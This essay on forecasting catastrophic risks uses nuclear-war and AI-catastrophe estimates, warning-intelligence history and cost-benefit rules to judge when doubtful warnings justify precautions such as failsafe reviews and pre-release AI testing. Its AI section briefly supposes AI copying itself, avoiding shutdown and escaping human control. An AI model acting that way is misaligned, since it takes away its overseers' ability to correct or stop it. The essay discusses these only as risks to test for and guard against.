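Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can currently tell whether 0.4 or 3 percent is the better estimate of extinction risk. Their argument is no reason to treat the risk as zero, and they don't say governments should do nothing. They support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which can be scored within years, and Narayanan co-wrote the paper that introduced LEAP.

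### How the evidence differs from the evidence about war

Scholars dispute the base rate of great-power war, but a nuclear catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity has no base rate because none has occurred. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer people. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some forecasters in the tournament started from zero events, while others counted one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years. Some used the rule of three, under which an event that has not happened in n years probably has a yearly risk below 3/n. For 77 years, that ceiling is 3.9 percent.

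Even this method fails for AI. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI popular, appeared only four years ago. If the risk of catastrophe had been 50 percent in each of those years, there would still have been a 6 percent chance of avoiding one. Those years are also a poor guide to the future, because AI systems are becoming much more capable.

AI developers and outside evaluators can test a system before its release, but no comparable test exists for a third world war. The sceptics in the 2023 study found theoretical arguments unconvincing, but the Forecasting Research Institute says they would become more worried if METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The worried experts would become somewhat less worried if years passed without such a finding. In 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model, which some LEAP panellists took as evidence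 that AI had become dangerously capable.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety than failing one is of danger. Testers may not look for the ability that matters, a system may behave differently once millions of people use it, and the next model will be able to do more. Tests can reveal a specific danger in time to act on it, but they can't provide the missing base rate for AI catastrophes.

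Researchers can study large wars partly because small ones are common, and small AI accidents might eventually help them judge warnings of AI catastrophe in the same way. The LEAP experts give a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and superforecasters give 70 percent. If such an event happens, both groups think there is a one in four chance that it comes by 2031. The experts' answers therefore imply a roughly 16 percent chance of such an event by 2031, a forecast that people will soon be able to check. Using such events to estimate the risk of extinction would require an extrapolation at least as large as Braumoeller's from past wars to a war that kills everyone, because a faulty program that shuts down a power grid is very different from an AI system that escapes human control.

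People in both fields have reasons to exaggerate the danger and reasons to play it down. A commentator who predicts a world war gets attention, and so does an AI researcher who predicts extinction. Warnings can help safety researchers get funding, and a company that calls its product dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. But the same company may play down the danger when a government proposes restrictions, just as a government that wants a war may promise that it will be short. Motives alone are therefore a poor guide to whether an estimate is too high or too low.

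Scores are a better guide, as they were for Tetlock's proliferation experts. AI experts have not yet had a comparable test, but more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has long written about the dangers of AI, will by then affirm that AI with general, human-like abilities exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

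## When a doubtful warning is worth acting on

Governments can't wait for forecasters to agree on whether the risk of a catastrophe is 1 percent or 5 percent, and often they don't need to, because a warning can be worth acting on even if it will probably prove wrong. The American intelligence analyst Grabo writes in *Warning Intelligence* that in early December 1941, an estimate of even a 10 percent chance that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor would probably have led the United States to disperse its fleet.

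A precaution is worth taking when

probability of the disaster × loss if it happens × share of the risk removed > cost of the precaution

The loss and the cost have to be in the same units, such as lives or money.

### Nuclear reviews on two estimates

The 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues gives most of these numbers for one precaution, failsafe reviews. In these reviews, each nuclear-armed state would check for ways it could launch a weapon by accident or mistake.

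| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Deaths if it happens, at least | 10 million | 10 million |
| Share of the risk removed | 20% | 10% |
| Expected deaths averted | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Multiplying medians gives only an approximate result, because the person with the median risk may not also have the median view of the reviews. The median expert's own two answers imply a cut of 0.5 percentage points, or 50,000 deaths. For superforecasters, the figure stays at 10,000 deaths. A quarter of the experts expected a cut of at least 2 points, or 200,000 deaths, while about a quarter expected little or none.

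Comparing these figures with a cost requires a dollar value for preventing a death, and American regulators typically use more than $10 million. At $10 million, the reviews are worth $100 billion on the superforecasters' figures and $500 billion to $1 trillion on the experts'. Reviews that cost $10 billion would be worth their cost on either set of figures, but a measure that removed just as much risk for $300 billion would be worth it only on the experts'.

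The survey also allows a rough estimate of whether a $500 million campaign for the reviews would be worth funding. The median expert thought it would raise the chance of adoption from 15 to 30 percent, and the median superforecaster thought it would raise it from 7 to 10 percent. Excluding the cost of the reviews themselves, the campaign would cost about $33,000 per expected death averted on the experts' figures in the table and $1.7 million on the superforecasters'. Both are well under $10 million, so the two groups' fivefold disagreement about the risk need not change the decision about whether to fund the campaign.

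### How sensitive an alarm should be

The rule applies to a single decision, but a government that watches for attacks must repeatedly decide how much evidence should trigger a warning. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar, describes the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Suppose an intelligence service watches 1,000 tense situations, of which 20 end in an attack. The figures below are invented.

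| Evidence needed for a warning | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 7 | 13 | 10 | 41% |
| Moderate | 15 | 5 | 98 | 13% |
| Weak | 19 | 1 | 392 | 5% |

Lowering the threshold for acting on a warning catches more attacks only by adding false alarms, though better intelligence could catch more without adding any. Lowering it from strong to moderate evidence catches eight more attacks and adds 88 false alarms, or 11 for each extra attack caught. Lowering it again, from moderate to weak evidence, adds about 74 false alarms for each further attack caught. Whether the extra false alarms are worth accepting depends on how much harm an unexpected attack would do compared with responding to a false alarm. Paté-Cornell argues in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* that nobody can choose a threshold without making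 this kind of value judgement.

False alarms also lead people to stop responding. Paté-Cornell's example is a smoke alarm so sensitive that its owners switch it off. If people ignored half the warnings in the last row of the table, the service would in effect catch nine or ten attacks, fewer than the 15 it would catch with a higher threshold and a public that still responded.

Tornado warnings provide some evidence of this. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that almost 80 percent of tornado warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false, and that forecaster James Spann is sure the false alarms killed people in 2011. After a tornado struck Joplin, Missouri, that year, the National Weather Service found that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent.

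Armies grow complacent too. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute, so several warnings that were correct when spies sent them looked false afterwards. Grabo writes that the French and Dutch then failed to alert their forces for the real attack on 10 May 1940. Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, had expected war in May 1973. According to a note in Betts (1978), *Analysis, War, and Decision*, he later complained that being wrong in May had left him unable to argue effectively with intelligence officers in October.

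Eli Zeira, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 1973, defended himself with a story about two parrots, retold by the Israeli research institute INSS (2024). A red parrot predicts war every day and a blue one predicts peace, and for thousands of days the blue one is right. Zeira asked which one you would believe. Betts's article has a similar story about a British Foreign Office official who supposedly spent 1903 to 1950 rejecting predictions of war and boasted, "I was only wrong twice." Both parrots are useless because neither ever changes its forecast. A useful forecaster might put the chance of war at 1 percent on most days and 10 percent on a few, though war would be unlikely even on those few.

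Stating the probability may also protect the forecaster's credibility. The Global Disaster Preparedness Center's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) recommends including the uncertainty in every warning and explaining false alarms afterwards.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

Research on surprise attacks has mostly found that the victims had some warning. The best-known study is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). According to the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, she found that American officials had plenty of relevant information, but it was scattered among many people and buried among irrelevant reports. There had also been three earlier alerts in 1941. She concluded that intelligence will never provide certainty and that "our plans must work without it".

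In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) turns this into advice for military planners, who often assume that an unmistakable warning will arrive in time. At one planning meeting, American officers argued for more than 90 minutes without agreeing on what such a warning would look like. Israel's plans in 1973 assumed 48 hours of clear warning in which to call up reserves. But Egypt's preparations looked routine because it had held exercises near the Suez Canal every year, and it sent some reservists home two days before the attack. Israel began a partial call-up only on the morning of the attack.

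Waiting makes a warning more reliable but leaves less time to act on it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of an attack that would do $100 billion of damage, and a $5 billion response now would prevent 80 percent of the damage. Acting now gains $11 billion on average ($16 billion of damage prevented minus the $5 billion cost). Waiting until the attack is certain avoids spending the $5 billion in the four cases out of five where no attack comes. But if the response can by then prevent only 10 percent of the damage, the average gain falls to $1 billion. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book that people hold back until they are certain the moment to act has come, "which is usually too late" (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

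Acting early doesn't help if the precaution is too small. On 5 October 1973, Elazar rightly put Israel's regular army on high alert and reinforced the front, even though the head of military intelligence thought war extremely unlikely. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* describes this as a clear case of risk management, but finds that it fell far short of what was needed to withstand the next day's attack.

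Betts blames most such failures on leaders, who often dismiss correct warnings, and he doubts that reorganising intelligence agencies can prevent this. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* suggests one reason leaders dismiss them. A leader who acts on a warning that proves wrong visibly loses political capital and damages relationships, but if a precaution works, there may be no attack to show that it was needed.

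Always assuming the worst isn't the answer either. Betts calls it a mixed blessing. According to E-International Relations' summary of his argument, treating every threat as serious is expensive and makes people less sensitive to the real ones.

These studies probably make acting on warnings look better than it is. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, points out that researchers have concentrated on isolated cases of failure. Few books are written about ignored warnings that turned out to be wrong. Grabo writes that before almost every failure somebody was right and didn't get a proper hearing, but with enough analysts, somebody will have predicted almost anything. The historical cases are good evidence that waiting for certainty is a mistake, but we can't tell from them how often acting on weak evidence would have been a waste.

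### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The rule seems to let anyone justify any precaution by imagining a large enough loss. A precaution that removes a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people averts 8,000 expected deaths. If we also count everyone who would never be born, removing a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction could outweigh any present need. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, because a stranger could use the rule to demand your wallet by threatening enough people.

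This objection is serious when nobody can estimate the chance of a danger, but not when the chance is 1 or 5 percent. People routinely insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that. Proctor (2024) advises analysts who issue warnings to focus more on possibilities than on probabilities. That may help them notice a danger, but a government can't decide from possibilities alone how much to spend on it.

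Estimates of very small risks are unreliable, so the rule can produce any answer, depending on which estimate is used. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance that a person in London would die from a Russian nuclear weapon within a month. Their highest estimate was four million times the lowest, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). In Carnegie's own workshops, 36 specialists and forecasters estimated how imagined crises would escalate. For one crisis with China, their estimates of the chance of nuclear strikes on an American state differed by twenty orders of magnitude.

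But the participants agreed much more on which steps towards nuclear war it would be most useful to prevent, so it can be possible to compare precautions without being able to estimate the total risk. Their answers also implied that if an adversary readied its nuclear forces for launch, there was a 40 to 45 percent chance that the alert would come before 100 people had died. The Carnegie Endowment therefore recommends paying more attention to preventing such early alerts.

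Some people would ignore any risk at or below a cutoff, such as one in a million. That rule lets them refuse the mugger, but it also means ignoring a thousand separate one-in-a-million risks, even though the chance that at least one of them happens is about one in a thousand.

### Precautions that make things worse

A precaution can also cause the war it is meant to prevent. Grabo notes that mobilising an army may deter an attack, but may also provoke the other side into striking first. Suppose mobilising would stop half of planned attacks, but would have a 3 percent chance of starting a war if the other side had not planned one. If the chance of a planned attack is 10 percent, mobilising lowers the risk of war to 7.7 percent. If the chance is 5 percent, mobilising raises the risk to about 5.4 percent. Mobilising reduces the risk only when the chance of a planned attack is above about 6 percent.

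*The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* recommends that a vulnerable state such as Israel mobilise whenever it is in doubt, even at very high cost. That may suit a country that an invasion could destroy within days, but it is much worse advice for nuclear powers. Grabo thinks the fear of provoking a nuclear war could outweigh the fear of a surprise attack. The same reasoning can favour restraint. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said in early 2025 that a rise in the chance of Russian nuclear use "from 5 to 15 per cent" would be extremely serious. The Carnegie Endowment reports that such fears partly explain why the United States was reluctant to give Ukraine long-range weapons.

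Striking first is the most extreme precaution. It makes a possible war certain, so a small chance of being attacked can hardly ever justify it.

A doubtful warning therefore best justifies precautions that are cheap, easy to reverse or useful even if the danger never comes. Britain's air-raid shelters saved lives even though the forecast that prompted them was ten times too high.

A good risk analysis can also reduce the work a precaution takes by showing where to concentrate it. In 1990 Paté-Cornell and a student estimated that failures of the space shuttle's heat-resistant tiles had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight. About 15 percent of the tiles accounted for 85 percent of that risk, so technicians could inspect those first instead of checking every tile with equal care.

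### One measure against war and one against AI catastrophe

Failsafe reviews meet these conditions well. Each government can start with its own weapons, and a review that finds nothing does little harm. None of the survey's respondents thought the reviews would increase the risk, but 8 percent of experts and 11 percent of superforecasters thought ending the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons would increase it, because that could slow the country's response and weaken deterrence.

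The main doubt about the reviews is how much they would achieve. Some respondents said that accidents are a small part of the risk, that nuclear powers already review their own systems, and that North Korea and Israel would probably not take part. Even if the reviews achieved only half of what the superforecasters expected, they would avert 5,000 expected deaths, worth $50 billion at the price used above.

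A comparable measure for AI is independent testing of the most capable models before their release. The LEAP experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1 percent if progress is slow. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so the expected loss is at least 8 million deaths. If testing removed 1 percent of the risk, it would avert at least 80,000 expected deaths.

That 1 percent is a guess, and the LEAP figure is disputed. In the nuclear survey, the median expert thought an "AI risk assessment" would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20 percent, and the median superforecaster said 7 percent. Those answers don't cover other kinds of AI catastrophe.

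The biggest drawback of testing may be delay. If AI were about to start saving a million lives a year through better medicine, holding back all of that progress for a month would lead to about 83,000 deaths, slightly more than the testing would prevent. Testing would then be worthwhile only if it was quicker or removed more of the risk. Tests run while developers are still finishing a model would cause much less delay.

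A ten-year ban on advanced AI would be far harder to justify. On the same assumption, it would lead to 10 million deaths, so at a 1 percent risk it would not be justified even if it removed the danger completely. At 5 percent, the LEAP figure for rapid progress, the expected loss is 40 million deaths, and the ban would be justified if it removed more than a quarter of the risk. But rapid progress would probably also bring larger benefits, so a ban would do more harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI would probably increase the risk, so they would reject the ban at any of these figures.

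Testing is also easier to reverse than either a ban or a release. A company can publish a model a month late, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. The response to a failed test can be gradual, starting with more tests or a release to fewer users. Because those steps do little harm if the alarm is false, the tests could be sensitive enough to raise many false alarms. A ban would require much stronger evidence.
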